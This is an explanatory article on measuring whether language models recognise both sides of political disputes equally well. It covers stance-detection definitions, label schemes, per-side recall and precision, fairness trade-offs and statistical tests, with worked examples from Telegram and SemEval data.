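# Testing whether AI models recognise both sides of a dispute equally well

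## What is stance recognition, and how does it differ from taking a side?

Stance recognition, also called stance detection or stance classification, is the task of reading a text and deciding whether its author is for, against or neutral towards a stated target. The target can be a person, an organisation, a policy, a movement or a claim. Early studies analysed congressional debates and online forum arguments. Research on social media grew quickly after 2016, when a public competition called SemEval released the first benchmark of tweets labelled for stance. Researchers now often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people read too slowly to label millions of posts.

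A model can recognise stances well on average and still do it better for one side than the other. For example, it might identify nine in ten posts that support a left-wing party but only seven in ten that support its right-wing rival. Or it might classify one army's official statements correctly but mistake its enemy's for neutral news. Testing for this gap requires defining the task clearly, because several similar tasks are easily confused with it and give different results.

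### Text and target in, label out

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes stance recognition as a task in which a system receives a text and a target and returns "for", "against", or a third answer when neither inference is likely. The correct answer for the same text can change with the target. For example, one of the paper's tweets, "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!", is "for" the legalisation of abortion but "against" the pro-life movement.

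"For" and "against" describe a stance on a particular target, not a political camp, so each side of a dispute is "for" some targets and "against" others. This matters when comparing sides. Suppose a model tends to answer "against" when in doubt. If the target is the legalisation of abortion, this tendency helps it classify tweets by opponents of abortion correctly, but if the target is reworded as the pro-life movement, it helps with tweets by supporters of abortion rights instead.

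A text can express a stance on a target without mentioning it. Another tweet in the dataset calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate" in the Republican line-up, and the target is Donald Trump. A reader who knows that the two men were competing for the same nomination will infer that the author is against Trump. The classifier that Mohammad and colleagues built did worse on tweets like this, scoring 37.9 out of 100 when the opinion was about something other than the target and 62.5 when it was about the target itself. Opinions about something else were also far more common in "against" tweets (about 27%) than in "for" tweets (about 5%). A model may therefore recognise one side better than the other because of how people on each side write, even if the model has no lean.

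### Stance, sentiment and ideology

A writer's stance can differ from their tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary," where the tone is negative but the writer supports the policy.

Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, write the difference as two functions. In the basic case, sentiment depends on the text T alone:

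Sentiment(T) = {positive, negative, neutral}

Stance takes the text, or the user U who wrote it, or both, and always needs a given target G:

Stance(T, U | G) = {favor, against, none}

They then checked how closely stance and sentiment labels match in the SemEval tweets, which carry both. Only about 35% of the "for" tweets have positive sentiment. Of the "against" tweets, 55% are negative and 33% are positive. Of the tweets about atheism, 60% are positive in tone, but 63% oppose atheism. Across the whole dataset, the association between the two labels is 0.12, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1.

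Aldayel and Magdy take the figure of 0.12 as a strong sign that sentiment and stance are independent, which goes a little too far. It pools targets for which the same tone can signal opposite stances. A joyful prayer counts as opposing atheism, for example, while joyful words about a candidate count as supporting her. Within a single target, tone probably carries more information about stance than 0.12 suggests, but not enough to identify it reliably. Mohammad and colleagues tested sentiment under favourable conditions, using human sentiment labels and choosing, for each target, the mapping from sentiment to stance that scored best. This method scored 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always giving the target's most common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier that uses only strings of words and letters. On climate change, it did worse than always giving the most common stance. A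 model that relies on tone will misread whichever side writes angrily in support of a target or politely against it.

Stance also differs from ideology. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) describes ideology as a stable system of ideas that a group shares and that holds across topics, whereas a stance attaches to one target and varies from person to person. For example, a conservative legislator can speak against a conservative government's bill. If a test takes its gold label, the answer it counts as correct, from the legislator's party, it will mark a model wrong for reading that speech correctly.

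In practice, people don't always keep to this distinction, and Daffara and colleagues note that two-way ideology detection is sometimes called stance detection. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), for instance, takes the conflict as its target and uses the labels pro-Palestine, pro-Israel and neutral. This is convenient when a dispute has two camps, but the labels name the sides directly, and nobody is "for" or "against" the conflict in the way someone can be for or against a bill.

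### Recognising a side, preferring it, writing for it

Stance recognition is a model's ability to identify which side a text takes. It is easy to confuse with opinion, which is the side the model's own answers favour, and with even-handed generation, which is the model's ability to write equally well for both sides when a user asks it to. Auditors usually check even-handed generation by requesting the same piece of writing for each side and comparing the results.

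Recognising a stance and taking a side are closely related tasks, and a model can be asked to do both. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from the ruling and opposition blocs of 23 countries. Their prompts ask a model first to identify the stance in a post and then to give its own response to it. They presented each post in seven ways and kept only responses that stayed reasonably stable. In its own responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%, while it supported 42% of those from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%.

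Those opinions are lopsided, but they are not evidence that the model misreads the ruling party, because a model has to understand what a post argues before it can reliably object to it. GPT-5.6 also does well at telling support from opposition when asked about someone else's view. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), it confused "for" with "against" in only 35 of 2,584 Chinese conversation records. Those records are not about Russian parties, and the count is not broken down by political camp, so it doesn't show whether the model reads all sides equally well. It does show that a model can tell support from opposition accurately and still have strong preferences.

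The reverse case also appeared in the politicians' posts. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any political group, which Osman and colleagues attribute to a general tendency to agree. A program that printed "support" without reading anything would also never oppose anyone, so a model could get a tolerant-looking opinion score without recognising stances at all.

Generation can also fail separately from recognition. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer a political questionnaire in assigned roles. The larger models separated the roles more clearly, but most models did not move towards the authoritarian end of the scale when given the authoritarian-left role. Answering a questionnaire in character differs from writing an essay, but most of the models could not properly voice this position on request, and they might still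 label an authoritarian-left speech correctly.

The evidence on whether a model's opinions affect how it recognises stance is indirect, because the relevant experiments concern hateful or harmful content. Debevc and colleagues found that most of their models lean libertarian-left on average, yet assigning them political roles changed hate-speech detection only modestly, less than model size did. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, also found that overall accuracy was about the same whichever political persona they assigned. However, personas of different ideologies differed in how readily they called content harmful, and on a politically targeted task they tended to defend their own camp's perspective. Overall accuracy can stay the same while errors shift from one side to the other. A model's score on a political questionnaire is not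 enough to determine how evenly it recognises both sides.

Stance recognition also differs from knowing where a party stands. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) tests knowledge of German politics with 4,788 official party answers from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice application. The model has to predict a party's answer from a proposition, the party's name and an election year, with no speech or post to interpret. A model could do well from memory alone and still misread a speech that departs from the party line.

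### Gold labels and the meaning of "neutral"

Most gold labels come from annotators, people who read each text and choose a label under written instructions. For the 2016 tweets, at least eight crowd workers judged each item. The organisers mixed in questions with known answers and dropped any worker who scored below 70% on them. Agreement averaged 73%. The organisers removed the 28% of items on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed, so scores on this dataset measure performance on the clearer texts.

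The third label, "neither", causes the most trouble. It merges two options that annotators could choose: "neutral", which required positive evidence of a neutral attitude, and "no clue". They chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of the items. A tweet granting that Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses would be neutral. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) explain in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* that they merged the options because a lack of evidence for either stance does not make a tweet's author neutral.

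Later work often writes "neutral" and means something else by it:

- For Li and colleagues, it covers texts with no discernible stance, unrelated texts, plain information and anything too ambiguous to call.
- *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on the platform Truth Social, adds vague, purely expressive and promotional replies.
- *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) reserves it for news articles with an objective tone and balanced quotation.
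- In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), which labels text written by models, it includes a roughly even account of pros and cons.

Some schemes split the label. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) separates "mixed stance" from "none", though "none" still includes unrelated text. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) separates "neutral" from "unrelated".

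These choices can favour a side. For example, a message might pass on a favourable news story about one party to a conflict without comment. The 2016 instructions tell annotators to count an echo of somebody else's favourable stance as support, whereas the Telegram study allows "neutral" for report-style messages, even from a politically aligned channel. If one camp mostly argues and the other mostly reports, the definition of "neutral" will strongly affect which camp a model appears to recognise better.

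Strong current models also make most of their mistakes when telling neutral texts from those that take a side. Of GPT-5.6's 655 errors on the Chinese conversations, 620 involved the neutral label. By contrast, Jev, a specialised model that only chooses among fixed options, made 373 cross-side errors on the same records, meaning that it assigned a text to the opposing stance. A test that counts only cross-side errors would have few GPT-5.6 errors to compare, even if the model labelled one side's texts neutral far more often than the other's.

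### Prompted models and trained classifiers

There are two common ways to build a stance recogniser. One is to train a classifier on texts that already have gold labels. The other is zero-shot prompting, which needs no labelled texts. The user describes the task to a general-purpose model, supplies the target and the text, and asks for a label. The wording of the prompt can make a large difference. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) uses a prompt that permits only the answers FAVOR and AGAINST, so the model cannot answer "neutral", and any misreading assigns the text's writer to the wrong side.

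Training on labelled examples used to give a clear advantage. In the 2016 competition, the best system scored 67.8 on five targets with labelled examples, and the best score on a sixth target without them was 56.3. The gap has since narrowed, and in some settings it has reversed. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6, given instructions but no examples, with Qwen2.5-7B, a much older and smaller model that they trained on each dataset. Their measure, macro-F1, averages over the three labels and penalises both missed texts and false alarms. On individual English texts, the trained model scored 79.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 78.1. On Chinese conversations with unfamiliar targets, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 and the trained model scored 60.9. However, *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that trained models labelled stance more consistently than the prompted models it tested on Chinese social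 media, where the system must also identify the target.

Trained classifiers and prompted models can also be uneven for different reasons. A trained classifier depends on the balance of its examples, which anyone with the dataset can check. In the 2016 data, 3.8% of the 395 training tweets about climate change opposed the claim that it is a real concern, which leaves about 15 tweets from which to learn how that side writes. A prompted model relies on associations from its general training, which can't be counted in this way, so the only practical way to find a lean is to test for one.

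### Who relies on the labels

Opinion researchers use stance recognition to estimate how much support a candidate or policy has. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists elections and advertising among the decisions that such analysis can inform. If a model recognises one side's posts more reliably than the other's, it can show a majority that doesn't exist. For example, suppose 1,000 posts are split equally between two parties, and a model recognises 90% of one party's posts and 70% of the other's, and labels the rest neutral. It will report 450 posts against 350, so with the neutral posts left out, equal support looks like a lead of 56% to 44%.

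Something similar may affect work on Swiss politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used models to rate parties' positions on bills, once from each of two bodies of text, and the two sets of ratings matched less well for the more conservative parties. One suggested reason is that conservative views are more dispersed. Another is that right-leaning speakers more often describe or evaluate political reality, while left-leaning speakers more often state the action they want, which is easier to map onto support or opposition. Either would make the estimates worse for one side even if the model had no prejudice.

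In content moderation, errors in stance recognition harm individual users. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists enforcing platform policy among the applications of stance detection. A platform might ban praise of a violent group, for example, but people who condemn the group often quote its slogans. If a model mistakes condemnation for praise more often in one community's posts than in another's, the first community loses more legitimate posts.

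Auditors of AI systems depend on models that can recognise stance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used GPT-5.4-mini to label the stance of training documents on eight policy issues. Its precision, the share of assigned labels that were correct, ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection, so the estimates are much less reliable for some issues than for others. Audits of a model's opinions often use a second model, a grader, to label what the first one writes. *Only a Little to the Left* checked an off-the-shelf grader against human labels, found it unsatisfactory and trained its own. Osman and colleagues checked their grader on 35 cases, and it labelled 31 direct replies and 28 comments correctly. That accuracy is respectable, but 35 cases are far too few to show whether the mistakes fall equally on both sides, and any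 imbalance in the grader would look like an opinion of the model under audit.

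## Which measures show that one side is recognised better than the other?

To find out whether a model makes mistakes equally often on both sides, an auditor has to count the mistakes separately for each side. Most published scores combine the two sides' mistakes. Separate counts give several measures, and a model can look even on one and lopsided on another.

### Recall, precision and cross-side error

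Call the two sides A and B. A model with three labels can assign a text from side A to A, call it neutral or assign it to B. Dividing each count by the number of A texts gives three rates that add up to 100%:

Recall on A = A texts assigned to A / all A texts

Neutral rate on A = A texts called neutral / all A texts

Cross-side error on A = A texts assigned to B / all A texts

The recall gap is recall on A minus recall on B. Because the three rates add up to 100% on each side, the gap splits into two parts:

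Recall gap = (cross-side error on B − cross-side error on A) + (neutral rate on B − neutral rate on A)

The two parts can have opposite signs, so a small recall gap may consist of two larger differences that partly cancel. The two parts also have different consequences. In an estimate of party support, calling a supporter's post neutral removes one supporter from that party's count, while assigning it to the rival party also adds one to the rival's count.

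Precision starts from the label that the model gave:

Precision on A = A texts assigned to A / all texts assigned to A

The denominator includes any B texts and neutral texts that the model wrongly assigned to A. Researchers often merge precision and recall into one number, F1, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 on A = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Why averages can hide a gap

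Overall accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by how many texts each label has. Suppose a test has 1,000 texts from each side and no neutral ones. A model with 80% recall on both sides scores 80%, and so does a model with 90% on A and 70% on B.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores, is also nearly the same for the two models, at 80.0 for the even one and 79.8 for the lopsided one. The lopsided model wrongly assigns 300 B texts to A, which lowers its precision on A to 75%, while its precision on B is 87.5%. High recall on a side therefore comes with low precision on it. F1 combines the two, so the model's 20-point gap in recall shrinks to a 4-point gap in F1, with 81.8 on A and 77.8 on B.

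Stance researchers often use a narrower average, which Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022) describe in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* as the mean of F1 on "for" and F1 on "against". Neutral texts affect it only when the model labels them "for" or "against". It also groups texts by label, not by side. If each side is "for" some of a test's targets and "against" others, a model that misreads one side loses recall on both labels, and its pooled scores on the two labels could be almost equal. To find the gap between the sides, an auditor has to regroup the texts by side before calculating the scores.

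### Three methods on the same Telegram messages

*A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* reports the counts needed to compare the two sides. One person labelled 736 messages from sixteen politically aligned channels: 253 as pro-Palestine, 253 as pro-Israel and 230 as neutral. The study then tested three methods against those labels. The first adds up weighted keywords from a list for each side. The second uses DeBERTa, a zero-shot model that estimates whether a message implies a label such as "pro-Palestine". The third uses BERTweet, a small model pre-trained on tweets, which the study fine-tuned on the labelled messages and always tested on messages held out of training. All three are far weaker than current chatbots, so their results are useful here as a worked example of the measures.

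The keyword method classified 156 of the 253 pro-Palestine messages correctly, labelled 84 neutral and labelled 13 pro-Israel. It classified 134 of the 253 pro-Israel messages correctly, labelled 72 neutral and labelled 47 pro-Palestine. Its recall is 61.7% on pro-Palestine messages and 53.0% on pro-Israel ones, a gap of 8.7 points. The evidence of a recall gap is weak, because the 95% interval, which accounts for sampling variation, runs from roughly 0 to 17 points.

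The difference in cross-side errors is much clearer. They affect 5.1% of pro-Palestine messages and 18.6% of pro-Israel ones, a difference of 13.4 points with an interval of about 8 to 19. The recall gap is smaller because pro-Palestine messages are more often classified as neutral (33.2% against 28.5%). The study calls direct confusion between the sides uncommon, which is fair for the total of 60 messages out of 506, but 47 of those 60 are pro-Israel.

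In one of its examples of such an error, a message reported that aid was sitting undelivered at a crossing into Gaza, blamed the United Nations and Hamas, and concluded that the humanitarian crisis was manufactured. The annotator labelled it pro-Israel. The keyword method found "Gaza" and words about a crisis, which are on the pro-Palestine list, but nothing that captured the argument. The pro-Palestine list is also longer, at 227 terms against 169, which the study gives as a reason for the higher recall on that side.

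The table shows all three methods. A positive recall gap means higher recall on pro-Palestine messages. The rates and intervals for each side are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Keywords | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 64.5% | 72.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| Recall, pro-Palestine | 61.7% | 43.9% | 75.1% |
| Recall, pro-Israel | 53.0% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
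| Recall gap, in points (95% interval) | +8.7 (0 to 17) | −26.5 (−35 to −18) | +2.0 (−6 to 10) |
| Neutral rate, pro-Palestine | 33.2% | 46.6% | 18.6% |
| Neutral rate, pro-Israel | 28.5% | 27.3% | 15.8% |
| Cross-side error, pro-Palestine | 5.1% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Cross-side error, pro-Israel | 18.6% | 2.4% | 11.1% |

The zero-shot model beats the keyword method on both accuracy and macro-F1, yet its recall gap is three times as large and favours the other side. Someone who chose between the two methods by their headline scores would pick the more lopsided one. Much of the gap comes from messages about Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis. When one message reported that Iranian air defences had shot down a drone, the annotator read it as pro-Palestine because of the regional alliance behind it, and the model called it neutral. (Whether the annotator's reading is the right one is open to dispute.)

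Precision gives the opposite ranking of the sides. About 90% of the messages that the zero-shot model labelled pro-Palestine had that gold label, compared with about 74% of those it labelled pro-Israel. However, the model missed more than half of the messages whose gold label was pro-Palestine.

The fine-tuned model's recall is nearly equal for the two sides, but it assigned 269 messages to the pro-Palestine side and only 224 to the pro-Israel side, so its precision is 70.6% for pro-Palestine and 82.6% for pro-Israel. The interval for that 12-point difference is about 5 to 19 points. Most of the imbalance comes from neutral messages, 51 of which the model labelled pro-Palestine and 23 pro-Israel. If the model had no lean, a split at least that uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tries. Recall on the two sides doesn't measure this lean because it leaves out neutral messages.

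These differences change which side appears more often in the archive as a whole. The keyword method labels 28.3% of the 87,617 messages pro-Palestine and 15.8% pro-Israel, while the zero-shot model labels 14.5% pro-Palestine and 27.4% pro-Israel. The fine-tuned model labels 27.9% pro-Palestine and 30.6% pro-Israel. The study treats this near-even split as a sign that the fine-tuned model is the most faithful of the three, because about the same number of messages was collected from each side's channels. But the two groups of channels may not take sides equally often, and the study finds that pro-Israel channels post more in the style of neutral reports.

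### Equal opportunity when the side is the answer

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a model to give a label to two groups at the same rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a model can meet this requirement while selecting the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. If the label truly applies more often in one group, demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model.

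They propose comparing only cases that have the same correct answer. Write Y for the correct answer, Ŷ for the model's answer and G for the group. A model satisfies equalised odds if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equal opportunity requires this only for y = 1, the favourable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

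In a test of two sides, the group and the correct answer are the same thing. No pro-Israel message has "pro-Palestine" as its gold label, so there is nothing to compare it with in the way the formula asks. The natural substitute is to treat "assigned to its own side" as the favourable outcome. Equal opportunity then becomes

Pr(assigned to A | side A) = Pr(assigned to B | side B)

which is equal recall.

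Equalised odds also requires the two sides to have equal false positive rates. The false positive rate on A is the share of texts from outside A that the model assigns to A. In a test without neutral texts, this requirement adds nothing, because every text outside A is a B text and the rate is 100% minus recall on B. With neutral texts, it can matter a great deal. The fine-tuned Telegram model wrongly labelled 79 of 483 other messages pro-Palestine (16.4%) and 39 of 483 other messages pro-Israel (8.1%), so it is far from equalised odds even though it comes close to equal opportunity.

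The original definition works unchanged when the groups come from an attribute of the author or the writing. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* sorts posts by dialect (African American or Standard American English) and by complexity, then compares recall between groups for posts with the same gold stance. Mistral's recall was up to 40 points lower for low-complexity posts against marijuana than for other posts against it. Dialect made less difference. The absolute gap by dialect, averaged over targets and stances, was between 4 and 9 points for the five models tested, all of which are now old.

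A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it recognises 90% of pro-Trump posts and 60% of anti-Trump posts in both dialects, it satisfies equal opportunity by dialect but has a 30-point recall gap between the sides. Unlike a comparison of sides, the attribute comparison has the advantage of holding the correct answer fixed.

### Equal recall conflicts with equal precision

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 texts come from side A and 300 from side B, none are neutral, and the model has 90% recall on both sides. It assigns 630 A texts and 30 B texts to A, so its precision on A is 630/660, or 95.5%. It assigns 270 B texts and 70 A texts to B, so its precision on B is 270/340, or 79.4%. The model misclassifies 10% of the texts from each side, but its precision is lower on B because A has more texts and the misclassified ones are all assigned to B.

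Precision can be equal here only if recall is unequal. For example, 96% recall on A and 70% on B gives 88.2% precision on both sides.

An equation from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why. With p for the share of cases that are positive, it reads:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but a different p (the share of cases that are actually positive), their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for both groups above a certain cut-off, so its false positive and false negative rates could not both be equal across the groups.

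Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for models that output probabilities. They consider three requirements:

- Calibration within groups: of the cases given a probability of 70%, 70% are positive in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive cases get the same average score in each group.
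- Balance for the negative class: truly negative cases get the same average score in each group.

A model can meet all three only if it can predict perfectly or the groups have the same share of positive cases. It can nearly meet them only if one of these is nearly true.

Both results assume that each group contains positive and negative cases, so they apply directly to groups such as dialects, where some authors support a candidate and others don't. Chouldechova's equation also holds for two sides if "is this text from A?" and "is this text from B?" are treated as separate tasks, with p at 70% for one and 30% for the other. In a test without neutral texts, equal recall makes the false positive rates equal too, so precision must differ unless the model is perfect or the sides are equally common. With neutral texts, equal recall no longer guarantees equal false positive rates, so precision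 can differ even when the sides are equally common. The Telegram sample had 253 messages from each side, and the fine-tuned model had nearly equal recall on them, but its precision differed by 12 points.

Precision also depends on the mix of texts in the test. The model with 90% recall on both sides would show 90% precision on both in a test split 50–50, and the imbalance would appear only when it was used on texts split 70–30. The Telegram study removed surplus pro-Israel examples to balance its labelled set, so its precision figures apply to that balanced mix. Recall doesn't change with the mix as long as each side's texts stay the same in kind, so a recall figure from a test is more likely to hold in real use. Whether recall is the measure that should be equal for both sides is partly a political question.

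### How much of a gap could be chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. For a recall r measured on n texts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √( r × (1 − r) / n )

and for a gap between two separate sets of texts it is

SE of gap = √( SE on A² + SE on B² )

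The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error. For the keyword method, the standard errors are 3.06 and 3.14 points, which combine to 4.38, so the interval is 8.7 ± 8.6.

This formula is unreliable when errors are rare. For example, the zero-shot model assigned only 6 of 253 pro-Israel messages to the wrong side. The Wilson interval suits small proportions better, and it puts that error rate between 1.1% and 5.1%. *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results, includes this interval (Chandrahas, 2026).

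A more serious problem is that the formulas treat texts as independent. Messages from one Telegram channel share authors, topics and phrases, so fifty of them carry less information than fifty from different channels. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

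If the true standard errors for the keyword method were twice the simple ones, the interval for its recall gap would be about −9 to 26 points, and the test would provide very little evidence about recall. The interval for the difference in cross-side errors would be about 2 to 24 points, which still excludes zero. But with only eight channels on each side, a couple of unusual channels could have a large effect on these results.

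Audits also tend to make many comparisons. Checking three measures on ten targets takes thirty comparisons, which at the usual 5% threshold will produce one or two false alarms on average, even if the model recognises both sides equally well. Chandrahas recommends correcting for every comparison made, including those a paper doesn't report. After such a correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in a published ranking were no longer significant, although the test used for the ranking had 14,042 questions.

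### Paired texts

An auditor can reduce the noise by testing matched texts. In a mirrored pair, two texts take opposite stances and match in everything else, so a difficult topic or an awkward sentence affects both. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the model got one text right and the other wrong. Let b be the number of pairs in which it got only the A text right, and c the number in which it got only the B text right. If the model is equally good on both sides, b and c should be about equal. The usual statistic is

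χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than 25 such pairs, Chandrahas's library uses an exact calculation instead.

For example, suppose a model is tested on 500 mirrored pairs. It gets both texts right in 400 pairs, both wrong in 40, only the A text right in 40 and only the B text right in 20. Recall is 88% on A and 84% on B. McNemar's statistic is 6.0, and the 95% interval for the 4-point gap is 1 to 7 points. If the auditor treated the A and B texts as two separate samples, the interval would run from −0.3 to 8.3 points and the gap would not be significant.

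Pairing helps to the extent that the two items in a pair tend to be both easy or both hard for the model. The same test works for cue-swap pairs, which differ only in a name or source and have the same correct answer.

### Showing that two sides are equal

The fine-tuned Telegram model has a recall gap of 2 points, which is not significantly different from zero, but this does not show that it recognises both sides equally well. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no important difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. An auditor who wanted a model to look fair could get such a result just by testing very few texts.

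Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that both sides are recognised equally well. The auditor first chooses a margin within which a gap would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap above +5 and a gap below −5. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For the fine-tuned model, that interval is −4.4 to 8.4 points, which extends above +5, so the data don't establish parity.

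Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results. A gap can be different from zero, equivalent to zero for practical purposes, both or neither. "Both" is common in very large tests. For example, with 50,000 texts per side and accuracy near 85%, a 1-point gap would be clearly different from zero and clearly inside a 3-point margin. The fine-tuned Telegram model's gap is "neither", so it is still unclear whether the model recognises both sides equally well.

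The result depends heavily on the margin, and no general rule sets it. Where theory offers no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. That is a poor rule for a fairness audit, because the smallest tests would get the widest margins. Tomek and colleagues prefer to base the margin on the size of difference that would change a decision. For example, if a model classifies posts to poll an evenly split public, recall of 90% for one party and 85% for the other creates a false lead of nearly 3 points if the model labels the posts it misses as neutral, and of 5 points if it assigns them to the rival party. A pollster who can't tolerate a false lead of that size needs a margin narrower than 5 points.

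An auditor who chooses the margin before seeing the results cannot fit it to them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its margin in advance and also runs a null test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An audit of stance recognition could run a similar test by randomly splitting one side's texts into two halves and checking that the method finds no gap between them.

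### How many texts a test needs

For separate samples, the number of texts needed on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ r on A × (1 − r on A) + r on B × (1 − r on B) ] / gap²

At about 85% accuracy, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,200 texts per side. Showing that a gap is smaller than 3 points takes about 2,400 per side, even if the true gap is zero. With 253 messages per side and recall near 75%, the Telegram test could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Clustering raises both the number of texts needed and the smallest gap a test can detect.

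Using mirrored pairs reduces the number of texts needed. If the model gets exactly one of the two texts right in 12% of pairs, about 1,040 pairs are enough to detect a 3-point gap. That is fewer than half as many texts in total as a test with unpaired texts would need.

Asking the model about the same text several times and averaging the answers also makes the estimate more precise when the answers vary from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, a paired test with 198 questions could detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The ten answers to a question still count as one observation, and after enough repeats, only new texts improve the estimate further.

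## What have comparisons of the two sides found?

Few studies score a model separately on opposing sides. Those that do have found gaps ranging from a few points to more than seventy, but the side the model recognises better changes with the dataset, the topic and even the prompt. Many of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the study that tests this most directly has problems in its design and statistics.

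### Right-leaning and left-leaning stances in American texts

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether models classify one side's stances more accurately than the other's. They sorted the items in three public datasets of American texts by political side, which gave 2,606 right-leaning and 1,499 left-leaning stances.

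| Dataset | Right-leaning items | Left-leaning items |
|---|---|---|
| BASIL (news articles) | Annotated as conservative or right (153) | Annotated as liberal or left (170) |
| SemEval-2016 (tweets) | Against atheism, "climate change is real", Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement or legalised abortion (1,342) | For "climate change is real", Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement or legalised abortion (639) |
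| Elections 2016 (tweets) | For Donald Trump, against Hillary Clinton (1,111) | For Hillary Clinton, against Donald Trump (690) |

Ng and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with four prompts. The simplest prompt asked whether a statement was for, against or neutral, without naming a target. Another prompt added the target. The other two asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and one of these also told it to consider the statement's political bias. For each combination of model, prompt and dataset, they calculated micro-F1 separately for the right-leaning and left-leaning items. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label.

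The two scores differed significantly in all three datasets. According to the paper's text, the models did better on left-leaning stances in BASIL and Elections 2016 and on right-leaning stances in SemEval. There were no significant differences between models or between prompts. Ng and colleagues concluded that the dataset determines the direction of the difference and that all the models have roughly the same bias. Telling a model to think about political bias first did not remove the difference. According to the abstract of the version published in 2025, too, the difference appears mainly at the dataset level.

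The models were weak at the task overall. Averaged across models, scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the dataset and prompt. One prompt left out the target, which partly explains the low scores because the correct answer often depends on the target.

### When side and answer word coincide

Almost half of the test's items come from SemEval, where every right-leaning item is a tweet "against" its target and every left-leaning item is a tweet "for" it. A model's right-leaning score on this part is therefore just its accuracy on "against" tweets, and its left-leaning score is its accuracy on "for" tweets.

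A model with no political lean might recognise 75% of "against" tweets and 60% of "for" tweets, whatever the target. On these data, it would seem to recognise the right 15 points better than the left. Rewording every target to express the opposite position would reverse the gap. The SemEval scores cannot distinguish this model from one that actually recognises conservative views more accurately.

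Models favour some answer words over others. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) measured how much models' performance varies across the stance labels for a single target. The variation was relatively large for Trump and for three of the SemEval targets here (abortion, the feminist movement and Clinton).

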